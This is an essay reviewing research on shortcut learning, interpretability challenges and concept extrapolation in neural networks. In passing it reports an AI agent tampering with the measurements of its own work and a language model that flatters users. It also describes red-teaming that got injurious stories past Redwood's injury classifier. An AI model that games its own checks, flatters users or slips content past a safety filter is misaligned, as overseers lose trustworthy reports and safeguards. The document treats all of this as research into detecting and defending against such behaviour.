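Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found several problems with these images. The textures included some color and bits of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave the networks more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

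Burgert and colleagues suppressed one image feature at a time. A standard network, ResNet50, kept 80% of its normal accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, where people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that the network relied mainly on local shape. A newer training method raised its score on the 6 × 6 grid to 62%, so this reliance isn't inherent to the type of network.

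But an edit that removes more information will cause a bigger drop in accuracy, whichever feature the network relies on. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to compare edits that do equal damage, measured by how much harder each edit made it to separate the 16 categories using simple image statistics. Contrary to Burgert's conclusion, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy at equal damage from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which distorts shape.

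I would not treat the reversal as final. Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffled grid with smooth warping, so part of the difference may come from the milder edit. Their damage scale also depends on the image statistics they chose, and the same blur could score higher or lower with a different set. The dispute is partly about two separate questions, since a network can classify by texture when texture and shape conflict and still recognize most ordinary objects without texture.

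### Other data and other runs

Four more checks are common:

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another source | Examples from a different hospital, camera or group of writers | Change in accuracy | The cue may exist there too, and a drop can have other causes |
| Matching | Examples from both classes that are alike in age, equipment or other factors | Accuracy when those factors can't help | Covers only factors that somebody recorded |
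| Leak checks | Inputs without the relevant part, or randomly assigned labels | Accuracy, which should be no better than guessing | Reveals that a leak exists, but not whether the network uses it |
| Several random seeds | The same training data, with different random starting weights | How often the networks agree | All the networks may learn the same cue |

Methods can differ widely in accuracy on data from another source. Lee and colleagues tested six tumor-classification methods on images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labeled training examples, and accuracy ranged from 67.7% to 90.4%. The reason for a drop in accuracy is often harder to find. For instance, when the network that predicted sex from retinal photographs did worse at a second hospital, eye disease seemed to explain most of the difference.

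Matching can remove a cue completely if someone has recorded it. Suppose drains appear in 80% of X-rays with a collapsed lung and 5% of the others. A network that relies only on drains then has an AUC of 0.875. If the test includes only X-rays without drains, its AUC falls to 0.5, the same as guessing.

If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets, a network can recognize the patient instead of the disease. One way to detect this kind of leak is to give each patient a random label, then train and test the network again. The random labels are unrelated to the disease, so a score clearly above chance means that information about the test labels has reached the network.

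Retraining a model with different random seeds can show that the data do not determine which rule it learns. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites work by D'Amour and others, who found that models with equal scores on held-back data can behave differently in stress tests. The models have to be compared on unusual inputs like these, because two networks that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of an ordinary test. In the tumor comparison, the two least accurate methods also had the largest spreads, of about 8 and 9 percentage points. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) warns that, because of this kind of variation, researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

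Agreement between runs is less informative. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) compared ten models trained on the same data and found that models trained only with labels became consistent when the dataset was large. The paper treats consistency as a sign that models use the same reasons for their predictions, which is plausible, but those reasons could be wrong. Lee and colleagues independently trained two networks on pictures of birds in which every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. On the most difficult combination of bird and background, the pair got 34.8% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Different starting weights didn't help, because the background was easier for both networks to learn.

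*DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) looks for alternatives more deliberately. It adds adjustable layers to a trained network and searches for settings that keep the network's accuracy but change its individual predictions. This requires no retraining, but every variant starts from the same network.

### Cues that people cannot list

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a particular cue, such as the drain, the background or the word "film", before they can build a conflict set, edit an input or match examples. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that people can't remove a shortcut until they know it exists. People can do this for visible cues, but nobody looking at photographs of cats would have listed the faint patterns that networks use to recognize them. When the intended rule is also hard to see, people can't even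 tell which inputs are unusual.

Requesting labels for the inputs the network is least certain about doesn't solve this. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains why with a simple classifier that has one reliable feature and one spurious one. If the classifier has learned the spurious feature, it is confident wherever that feature is strong, including on conflict items, where the feature indicates the wrong label. Selecting inputs by uncertainty therefore misses the conflict items and picks inputs the classifier already gets right.

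Researchers can avoid the problem by planting the rule themselves. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes small networks that use eight inputs, such as radiation doses, to decide whether to escalate a clinical request. In some of the training data, one rule for escalating applied only when another did too, so the data never showed what should happen when it applied alone. Since the researchers knew the rules, they could check the networks on 416,809 test requests and confirm each planted flaw. Three networks meant as flawless controls were right more than 98% of the time but still made between 2,742 and 5,803 errors each, probably because their training had left parts of the input range uncovered.

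A puzzle can have good answers other than the planted rule. In the logic puzzles of *ABD* (2026), models must find a rule that picks out the exceptions to a general pattern, and they can find valid rules with fewer exceptions than the planted one. Some of these may be long lists of special cases that fit the examples shown, so *ABD* also groups the answers by length and tests them on new cases.

For some planted rules, an ordinary test is enough. If the rule is the parity of three hidden positions among 50 bits, each of the 19,599 rival choices of positions disagrees with it on about half of random strings. Sixty random test strings therefore contain about 30 conflict items for each rival, without anyone having to select them. A conflict set is needed only when a rival agrees with the rule much more than half the time.

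Generators extend this control to cues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) generated data with two hidden features and varied how well each predicted the label and how easily a network could pick it up. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer made a network rely too much on the easier feature, even when the other predicted the label better. The main drawback of generators is that real data may contain cues nobody thought to build in. *Bad Genius* addresses this by having a program propose edits without access to the list of planted cues.

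### Classifiers that disagree

Another remedy is to have the learning algorithm produce the rival rules. Lee and colleagues do this with a method called DivDis, which has three steps:

1. Train one network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which has to label all the training examples correctly.
2. At the same time, show the network unlabeled examples from the data it will face later, and penalize the heads if knowing one head's answer helps predict another's.
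3. Find the unlabeled examples on which the heads disagree most, obtain the correct labels for a few of them, and keep the head that does best.

The penalty is designed to make the heads' answers independent rather than opposite, because a head that always contradicts another still uses the same feature. On the bird pictures, DivDis got 82.4% right on the most difficult combination, compared with 34.8% for the independently trained networks.

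This can work even when people can't see either rule, because they only need the correct label for a few examples, which could come from a biopsy or a medical record.

HappyFaces, a benchmark from the company Aligned AI, tests whether a method can find two rules that fit the same labeled images. These images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written on them and unsmiling faces with "SAD", so a network could learn to classify them by expression or by word. The unlabeled images also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". The mix rate is the share of unlabeled images with such a mismatch. The method has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, and the final test has equal numbers of all four combinations of expression and word.

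A score of 0.75 on this test means very little. If both classifiers read the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time, which averages 0.75. Two classifiers that get the matching images right and guess on the mismatched ones also score 0.75. Aligned AI reported 0.925 for its method at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 0.903 for mix rates from 0% to 30%. If the classifiers made no mistakes on the matching images, 0.925 would mean 85% accuracy on the mismatched ones.

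DivDis works best at a mix rate of about 50%. At 10%, the two correct classifiers disagree on only a tenth of the unlabeled images, while independent classifiers would disagree on half. So if the heads were fully independent, then on at least 40% of the images, at least one head would be wrong.

Critics of HappyFaces raised several objections:

- It resembles a clustering problem more than a test of how a network handles unfamiliar data. A program could sort the unlabeled images into four groups, use the labeled images to identify two of them, and then try both ways of assigning the other two.
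- Someone could cut each image in half and train one classifier on the face and the other on the word. Aligned AI considers this cheating, because it relies on knowing the features in advance.
- Real data may have more than two possible rules, so two classifiers may not be enough.

The clustering objection seems right, but it doesn't make the benchmark useless, since a method that reliably finds the groups would also help with real data. A bigger limitation for studying rules that people can't see is that both features in HappyFaces are obvious, so the benchmark can't show whether a method would find a feature that nobody had noticed.

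*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025, including researchers from Aligned AI) presents ACE, a method that encourages heads to disagree only on the unlabeled examples where they already differ most. Users set a minimum mix rate, which determines the number of these examples. Averaged over six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did better than the other methods when the true rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% or more but poorly at lower ones. These comparisons used the test labels to match heads to concepts, so they assume that someone can choose the right head afterwards.

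Daniels and colleagues also used ACE to detect when an AI agent had tampered with the measurements of its own work. It came within one percentage point of the best method on one dataset, and on the other it beat the simpler methods but still trailed the best one. *CoinRun* (2023) reports applying ACE to the coin game and calls success in one test environment a good start.

How well disagreement methods work depends on the unlabeled data. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT, the method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022). D-BAT trains each new classifier to contradict the earlier ones, so it worked best when the cue and the rule always disagreed on the unlabeled examples, while DivDis worked best when the two were unrelated. Under other conditions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.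 *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that needs no separate unlabeled data.

The type of network also matters. Using the second-best network or the second-best form of earlier training lowered the score by up to 20 points. Benoit and colleagues could change the unlabeled data so that one type of network learned the intended rule while another did no better than guessing, and they could also change it so that the two networks' results were swapped.

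Greater disagreement between models can lower their accuracy on ordinary data. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) reports experiments with photographs of faces in which ethnicity was the cue. With more unlabeled images, the share of models that stopped relying on ethnicity rose from 6% to 24% while accuracy on ordinary data stayed high. Groups of models that disagreed more were still less accurate on average.

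Daniels and colleagues also warn that heads may learn to disagree about something unrelated to either rule. Benoit and colleagues found that training more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement. All the heads come from the same learning process, so a rule that is hard to learn by gradient descent, such as a long parity, is unlikely to appear among them. A few labels can identify the better head, but they can't show that none of the heads learned the intended rule.

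## Recovering the rule from inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a network's internals to try to work out which rule it computes. The field's best-known success, the discovery of a clock-like method for modular addition, came from a task that the researchers had picked themselves and whose rule they already knew. In 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT set a harder test by making up two rules, training a small network on each, and publishing the networks without the rules. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* explains that he wanted a problem that solvers couldn't choose to suit their methods. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, although Casper accepted one of the solutions only with reservations.

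### Distance from one digit

One of the rules labeled handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. Casper chose an image of a "1" as a template. The L1 distance between two images is the sum of the absolute differences in brightness at each of the 784 pixels. Images at a small or large distance from the template got the label 1, and images at a medium distance got the label 0. A small convolutional network trained on 50,000 labeled images correctly labeled 95.58% of the test images.

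The rule can be stated in one sentence, but people looking at the two classes wouldn't easily think of it. The discussion under *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* includes one wrong guess, that one class consisted of images slanting slightly from top left to bottom right.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had the network and the images, but not the correct labels. They started with the last hidden layer, whose 200 units each produce one activation per image. The two directions in which these activations varied most accounted for about 90% of their variation across the images. Plotted along these directions, the images formed a V, with those the network labeled 0 at the corner and those it labeled 1 along the two arms.

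They then generated images that activated each unit as strongly as possible. Some units responded to a shape like a "1" and others to its negative. The template, which Casper had published as a hint, was the furthest point on one arm. The furthest digit on the other arm was a "0", which didn't help. But when Heimersheim and Hobbhahn swapped black and white in the template, the inverted image matched the direction of that arm perfectly.

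After some trial and error, they found a formula that uses the image, x, and the template, c, with 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one. It subtracts ½ from every pixel of the template, multiplies the result by the image pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. This gives a score, x·(c − ½). The label is 0 if the score lies between two cutoffs and 1 otherwise. These labels matched the network's on 96.2% of the images.

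The formula doesn't mention distance, but for a black-and-white template it is the same rule. Where the template is black (c = 0), the difference at that pixel is x. Where it is white (c = 1), the difference is 1 − x. Both cases fit a single expression:

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½)

Adding this up over all pixels gives

L1 distance = sum(c) − 2x·(c − ½).

Since sum(c) is the same for every image, a higher score means a smaller distance. For example, if the template is the four pixels 1100, the image 1000 has a score of ½ and a distance of 2 − 1 = 1. The template's inverse, 0011, has a score of −1 and a distance of 2 + 2 = 4, the largest possible. The real template has some gray pixels, but the equation still holds exactly when the other image has only black and white pixels.

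This also explains why the network had detectors for an inverted "1", which no handwritten digit resembles. White pixels outside the template's stroke lower the score, so a thick "0" comes closer to the inverse than most digits do.

Casper regrets publishing the template, because it allowed one person to find the rule just by playing with the network, but is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. That is plausible, since some units already responded to a shape like a "1", but the template let them identify both arms exactly. Their solution is strong evidence that researchers can confirm a simple rule inside a network, but weaker evidence that they can discover one without help.

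### Switching parts off and swapping them

A formula can match a network's answers without describing how the network reaches them. Researchers check for this with ablation, disabling part of the network to see what changes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had identified 48 units as detectors for the template and 31 as detectors for its inverse. The other 121 seemed to do nothing.

The researchers first tried to disable the inverse detectors by setting them to zero, but the network then labeled almost every image 1. Zero did not turn these detectors off because their baseline is normally negative, so the researchers instead set each unit to its lowest value in the data. For images closer to the inverse, disabling the inverse detectors this way reduced the network's performance to chance, while disabling the template detectors made almost no difference. For images closer to the template, the results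 were reversed.

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a more demanding test. Redwood objects to replacing activations with zero or their average because this can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. It prefers to insert the activation that the same part of the network has on another input. That value does occur in normal use, but it carries no information about the current input.

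Suppose a network receives three numbers and answers "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. Someone claims that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part C doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing tests the claim as follows:

1. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activation with its activation on another input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
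3. Replace B's activation with its activation on another input whose second number is greater than 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
4. Replace C's activation with its activation on any random input.
5. Let the rest of the network compute an answer from this mixture.
6. Repeat this for many inputs and measure how much of the network's performance survives.

In a deeper network, the same procedure applies to the parts that feed into A and B. If the explanation is right, none of these replacements should matter.

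For the digit network, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn replaced the idle units' activations with activations from random images. If a detector should have been inactive, they used its activation from another image on which it should have been inactive. If it should have been active, they used its activation from an image with a similar score. With all these replacements made at once, the network gave the same label as before for 93% to 94% of the images. Casper considered this the most convincing part of the solution. The result shows that the last hidden layer passes on little besides the score, but not how the earlier layers calculate that score from the pixels.

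### A rule for pairs of numbers

The other challenge used pairs of whole numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112. The code that labeled them starts with z = 0 and then does the following:

1. If x² is less than 200√y, add 3 to z.
2. If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Raise x to the power of 1.5, drop the decimals, and take the remainder after dividing by 8. Subtract 5 from this remainder and add the result to z.
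4. If z is now below −3 and x + y is less than 133, add 5.5.
5. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

The third step changes irregularly with x, so different values of x can produce quite different patterns of labels:

| x | Amount added in step 3 | Labels as y goes from 0 to 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −5 | 0 up to y = 1, then 1 up to 48, then 0 |
| 30 | −1 | 0 up to y = 20, then 1 |
| 44 | −2 | 1 up to y = 63, then 0 up to 93, then 1 |
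| 111 | −4 | Always 0 |

Casper trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 12,769 pairs, and it labeled 98.6% of all pairs correctly. Casper also published a picture of all the correct labels, so the challenge was to find the code that generated them.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tested the attention mechanism, which controls how much information each position takes from the others. When they fixed it at its average settings for every input, the network still labeled 92.7% of pairs correctly. This simplified network works mostly by looking up numbers. It looks up one value for x and one for y and adds them, then does the same with a second set of values. If both totals exceed their thresholds, the answer is 1. These four lists of values reproduced 91.5% of the original network's answers.

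They also used causal scrubbing to test the claim that only these two yes-or-no comparisons matter, and the network kept about 94% of its performance. Nothing they found resembled the squares, roots or remainders in Casper's code. They concluded that the network had memorized its training data in compressed form and interpolated most of the remaining pairs, labeling them like their neighbors. If so, nobody could read the code from the weights, because the network had never learned it.

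### Interpolation or an algorithm?

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" and concluded that if networks usually interpolate instead of learning programs, the neat algorithm found for modular addition is a poor guide to what researchers will find elsewhere. Researchers may then understand a network very well and still learn little about the subject it was trained on.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see the missing code as a failure, because their goal was to explain the network and they didn't expect the code to help predict the network's behavior. This seems too dismissive, because the code agrees with the network on 98.6% of pairs, more than their four lists do, although it can't predict which pairs the network gets wrong.

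The pessimistic conclusion also depends heavily on one unusual rule. The network received each number as a separate symbol and saw an average of about 56 training pairs for each value of x, so it could learn the effect of step 3 for each x separately, without a formula. A formula wouldn't be much shorter than a table of these effects. Casper's code has about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits at eight bits per character. A table that gives each x a pattern of labels and up to two points where the label changes needs fewer than 1,900 bits. In modular addition, by contrast, one circular arrangement works for every number, so a network that finds it needs to store much less than a full table.

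For every x, the correct label either stays the same for all y or changes once or twice. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* argues that the network learns which of these patterns each x follows and roughly where the changes occur, rather than merely interpolating.

The sum of four of the 1,024 units in one layer reproduces 98.7% of the network's answers. Attention seems to matter more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought. With all eight attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) fixed at their averages, the network gives its original answer for 92.9% of pairs. Leaving two of the heads free raises this to 98.9%. A simple classifier recovered x perfectly from the network's activations after the attention step, but recovered y only 78% of the time. Imprecise information about y would explain why the network makes mistakes near the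 points where the label changes and none for values of x that always have the same label. Casper had asked about these mistakes, which the original solution didn't explain.

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. If one of the looked-up values rises steadily with y, requiring the total to exceed a threshold is the same as choosing a cutoff for y that depends on x. Two such conditions can produce at most one unbroken run of ones for each x, but x = 44 has two runs. The four-list account is therefore probably incomplete rather than wrong. The four-unit analysis also has weaknesses, because its supporting units were deliberately selected and nobody independently tested the mechanism. According to a later comment on that analysis, the network may have learned the patterns as an algorithm and the cutoffs by interpolation.

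For Casper's network, the difference between a table and a formula has no practical effect, because there is no way to enter x = 200. It matters when a network has to handle larger inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes networks trained to pick the highest-priority item from a set of 16. It reports errors of a few thousandths of the priority range, which went unnoticed with 16 items but determined which item the networks picked from thousands. With random priorities, the average gap between the top two items is about 6% of the range for 16 items and 0.02% for 5,000.

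Some networks fail even at sizes between those in their training data. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) found sharp drops in accuracy at such sizes and concluded that the networks had learned a separate solution for each size. To find out whether a network learned an algorithm, researchers should therefore leave some intermediate sizes out of training and test those as well.

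### What a passing score can miss

An explanation can pass causal scrubbing even if it is incomplete or wrong. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a unit detects. For example, a network might detect the drain used to treat a collapsed lung rather than the collapsed lung itself. The explanation that it detects the lung would still pass on any data in which the two always occur together. Causal scrubbing therefore needs a conflict set, where the two features occur separately, just as much as tests from outside the network do.

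Parts of a network can also cancel each other out. Suppose one part applies a rule of thumb and another suppresses it where it doesn't work. On inputs where the rule of thumb works, the second part only makes the network's output worse, so an explanation that leaves out the second part may appear to account for all of the network's performance.

Average error can stay the same even when most of the answers change. Suppose a network computes sin(x) and someone tests it on data where the right answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, its average squared error is ½. If scrubbing changed the network's output to cos(x), the average error would still be ½, so the explanation would get a perfect score. Comparing the answers for each input, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did with the digits, avoids this problem.

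More detailed explanations also tend to get lower scores, because they allow more replacements. Redwood Research tested a small transformer that checks whether parentheses match, as in "(())" but not "())(". Parentheses match if there are as many closing as opening ones and none closes before it has opened. Redwood had found parts of the network that seemed to make these two checks. When it tested explanations that traced one of the checks back through the network, the network kept 88% or 84% of its performance, compared with 72% for an explanation that traced both. An explanation that claimed only that every part of the network matters would score 100%, because it would allow no replacements, but it wouldn't show how the network checks parentheses.

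Redwood also tested a popular explanation of how small language models continue repeated text, which is that they look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. The simple version of this explanation kept only 35% of the performance, and Redwood had to add several complications to reach 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that negative results like these led the team to give up interpretability research within months. He also doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that isn't a toy.

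### Networks with a few hundred weights

Knowing the intended rule doesn't make a network easy to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks read the list one number at a time. ARC studied three of them closely and also built better versions by hand:

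| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of hand-built version | Does ARC understand the trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

The hand-built network for two numbers has two hidden units, which replace negative values with zero. After reading a 3, they hold 3 and 0. If the next number is 5, they change to 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The outputs are the differences between the units, 2 − 0 = 2 and 0 − 2 = −2. The first output is larger, so the second-largest number is in the first position. The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly unequal, so it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists.

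Under ARC's strict standard for understanding, an explanation has to predict the network's accuracy from its weights, without testing the network on examples. ARC also measures, in bits, how surprising the facts are that the explanation has to check about the weights. The explanation is complete if the total surprise, including any left in the accuracy itself, is no more than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. For the network with 10 weights, the total is about 40 bits. Most of it comes from checking that certain pairs of values are almost exactly equal, which training probably had to arrange.

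For the network with 432 weights, ARC worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raised the maximum. Others approximate the largest number with one position left out. These maximums are useful because the smallest of them, taken over every position, is the second-largest number. For the list 4, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives maximums of 9, 7 and 9, so the answer is 7.

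ARC used this idea to build its own network, which needs 22 hidden units. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one, and most of the 11 units it hadn't explained are more densely connected than the other 5. Readers who worked on the problem found more structure, including activity that moves in a spiral and encodes a number's position by its angle.

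ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random lists. Running it on 1,000 lists gives an estimate with a typical error of only 0.7 percentage points. ARC's standard is much stricter than Casper's, and many useful explanations would fail it. But this network has only 432 weights, and because it is so hard to explain, the same methods are unlikely to fully explain a large language model.

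### From weights back to programs

Researchers have had more success when they design networks to be readable. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a special type of transformer. One task was to output the parity of the last two bits. With one layer, the method succeeded in all three training runs if the network had an attention head and a small feed-forward part. The head can fetch the previous bit, and the feed-forward part can combine it with the current one. Without either component, every run failed, with an error close to that of always answering ½. The programs from the successful runs averaged 25 lines, although the rule takes only one.

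Other methods start with ordinary transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates them into RASP, a programming language whose operations resemble the steps inside a transformer. This method rewrites the whole network as a program, then uses interventions to find a small part that is enough to do the task (*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, 2026). It has recovered readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks and artificial languages. Another method uses an explanation of how the network works to prove a minimum accuracy for it. This is a stronger guarantee than a good score on a sample, but the proofs are hard to extend to large networks.

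In 2026, researchers began asking language models to read weights directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a game-playing network and no tools. It identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) tested whether Astra could tell which of two versions of a small language model tended to flatter users. Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone, but it got all three pairs right when it could also see the models' attention patterns on prompts it had written.

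Network size also matters. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, reliably read networks with 353 weights but did worse on networks with 3,457.

Astra can also write a network's weights without training it, and these networks are much easier to read than trained ones. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a Breakout network in which Astra set only 4% of the weights, mostly to large values. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, translated it into Python code that matched the network in every game state. In a Breakout network trained by reinforcement learning, nearly all of the weights were in use and most were small. The translation shows that a model can recover a program that another model put into the weights, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can recover rules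 learned by gradient descent.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested whether such readings come from the weights or from familiarity with common datasets. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image networks with about 125,000 parameters. The prompt described the inputs only as red, green and blue, whereas the Breakout prompt had explained what each input channel represented. Claude recognized networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network so that it no longer worked, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10.

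Ahmed then reordered a working network's outputs, moving the vehicles from their standard CIFAR-10 numbers (0, 1, 8 and 9) to 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude correctly grouped these four outputs together, but it named them after the animals that normally have those numbers, for instance mistaking the airplane output for the bird output. This shows that a model can find real structure in a network's weights and still be wrong about what the structure means. These were mostly single runs with one model, so they don't show how often such mistakes occur.

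## Should human-interpretable concepts be the target of generalisation?

Many researchers want neural networks to generalize along concepts that people understand. Parity, modular addition and the other rules that networks learn and people miss suggest an argument against making this a requirement:

1. Networks reliably learn certain rules from examples.
2. People who see the same examples do not infer those rules.
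3. So a learner can generalize reliably along a rule that people cannot infer.

The evidence for the first premise is good for mathematical rules. For example, a trained network can fill in every missing entry of the addition table modulo 97. The evidence is weaker for photographs, because the faint patterns networks use work on new images from the same source but often fail when the images are blurred or noisy. The premise covers those patterns only if "reliably" means "on new cases from the same source".

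Researchers have tested the second premise, that people cannot infer these rules from the same examples, less than one might expect. For modular addition and sparse parity, it is a safe guess based on people's difficulty with parity over just three features. The best direct evidence comes from medicine, where doctors looked at retinas for over 150 years without noticing any sign of the patient's sex. The premise must also be limited to people working by eye, because sparse parity is easy to solve with a computer.

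The conclusion is modest but does follow, since a single such rule is enough to show that inferability isn't necessary for generalisation. Rules that people can infer might still generalise better overall. Parity and the distance rule for handwritten digits are still human-interpretable, because people can apply them once someone explains them. Showing that networks can also do without interpretable concepts would require patterns that nobody has managed to put into words. Photographs probably contain some, but the first premise is weakest for photographs.

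### What does not follow

Networks can learn some rules perfectly, but the argument doesn't show that a network trained on labels for a human concept will learn that concept. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical classifier trained on pictures of wolves on snow and foxes on grass. It can label every training picture correctly by telling white backgrounds from green ones, but if it does, it will mislabel a wolf in a meadow.

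People may still be able to understand a rule they failed to infer. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the claim that all sufficiently large learners do learn the same concepts from the claim that they all could. Parity counts against the first claim but not the second, because a child who can count can learn the rule from a one-sentence explanation.

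### Aiming at human concepts

The main reason to aim for human concepts is that they make a system easier to control. People have to predict what the system will do in situations they haven't tested and notice when it goes wrong. If it classifies situations the way they do, they can predict its answer by asking themselves the same question.

Franklin's team, which includes Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI, points out that human concepts need updating. Nearly all of them refer to sets of features that usually occur together but can separate. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because the other features of death accompanied it. A police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Most definitions now refer to the brain, and a technology for rebuilding brains would force another change. The team calls this separation of features "model splintering". Concept extrapolation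 means extending a concept to cases where its usual features have separated, while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. *Concept extrapolation key posts* describes it as necessary and almost sufficient for aligning AI, that is, for getting AI systems to do what people want.

Armstrong is more cautious in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview. He says that no theory shows that the method must work or that it must fail. He counts the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success. But some concepts develop in more than one direction. The old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm things feel, so an instruction to learn the human concept of temperature would be ambiguous.

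Another of his examples uses pictures with the same digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A network has hundreds, because every curve of either digit predicts the label. Later data determines which features are worth telling apart. The top and bottom digits matter if zeros appear above ones, while the left and right halves matter if the left half of one digit appears next to the right half of another. Nothing in the training data favours the human way of dividing up the picture.

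Franklin and colleagues say that only concepts with a mathematical definition avoid splintering. Parity therefore extends to new cases more clearly than "death" does, although people learn "death" far more easily from examples.

Redwood Research tried to train one human concept, physical injury, so thoroughly that people could rely on it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used one language model to continue pieces of fan fiction and a second, the classifier, to block any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. They trained the classifier in stages:

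1. Contractors labeled about 166,000 passages as injurious or harmless, and the classifier learned from the labels.
2. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier mistook for harmless ones.
3. Another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased these passages to produce more of them.
4. Contractors wrote further passages with a tool that highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate.

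After each round of attacks, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, even labelling the examples required eight pages of instructions for edge cases. Injuries to vampires counted, but injuries to zombies and AIs did not.

The training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors with the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to get an injury past it, up from 13, and those without the tool needed 44 minutes, up from 20. On ordinary passages, the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, the same number as the version trained without attacks. With so few misses, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

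The classifier missed so little because the team blocked every passage it rated as more than about 0.18% likely to involve injury. That included 24.5% of the harmless passages in the test, so about nine in ten blocked passages were harmless. The rule was therefore much broader than "injury", yet readers liked the continuations that got through about as much as unfiltered ones. For this job, a very cautious rule came close to replacing the human concept.

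The classifier still missed some blatant injuries. After the paper appeared, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes constructing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Daniel Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the project had fallen well short of its aim. At a normal cutoff of 50%, the classifier judged more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation passages harmless, although about two-thirds of them were injurious.

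Astral Codex Ten uses murder to illustrate two possible causes of such failures. An AI might fail to predict that arsenic in food kills people, or it might predict this correctly but have learned "don't kill adults" because its training examples included no children. Some of the classifier's mistakes were of the first kind. In one story, a crate would crush Jackie's legs unless she pressed a button in time, and then time ran out. The classifier did not infer that her legs were crushed.

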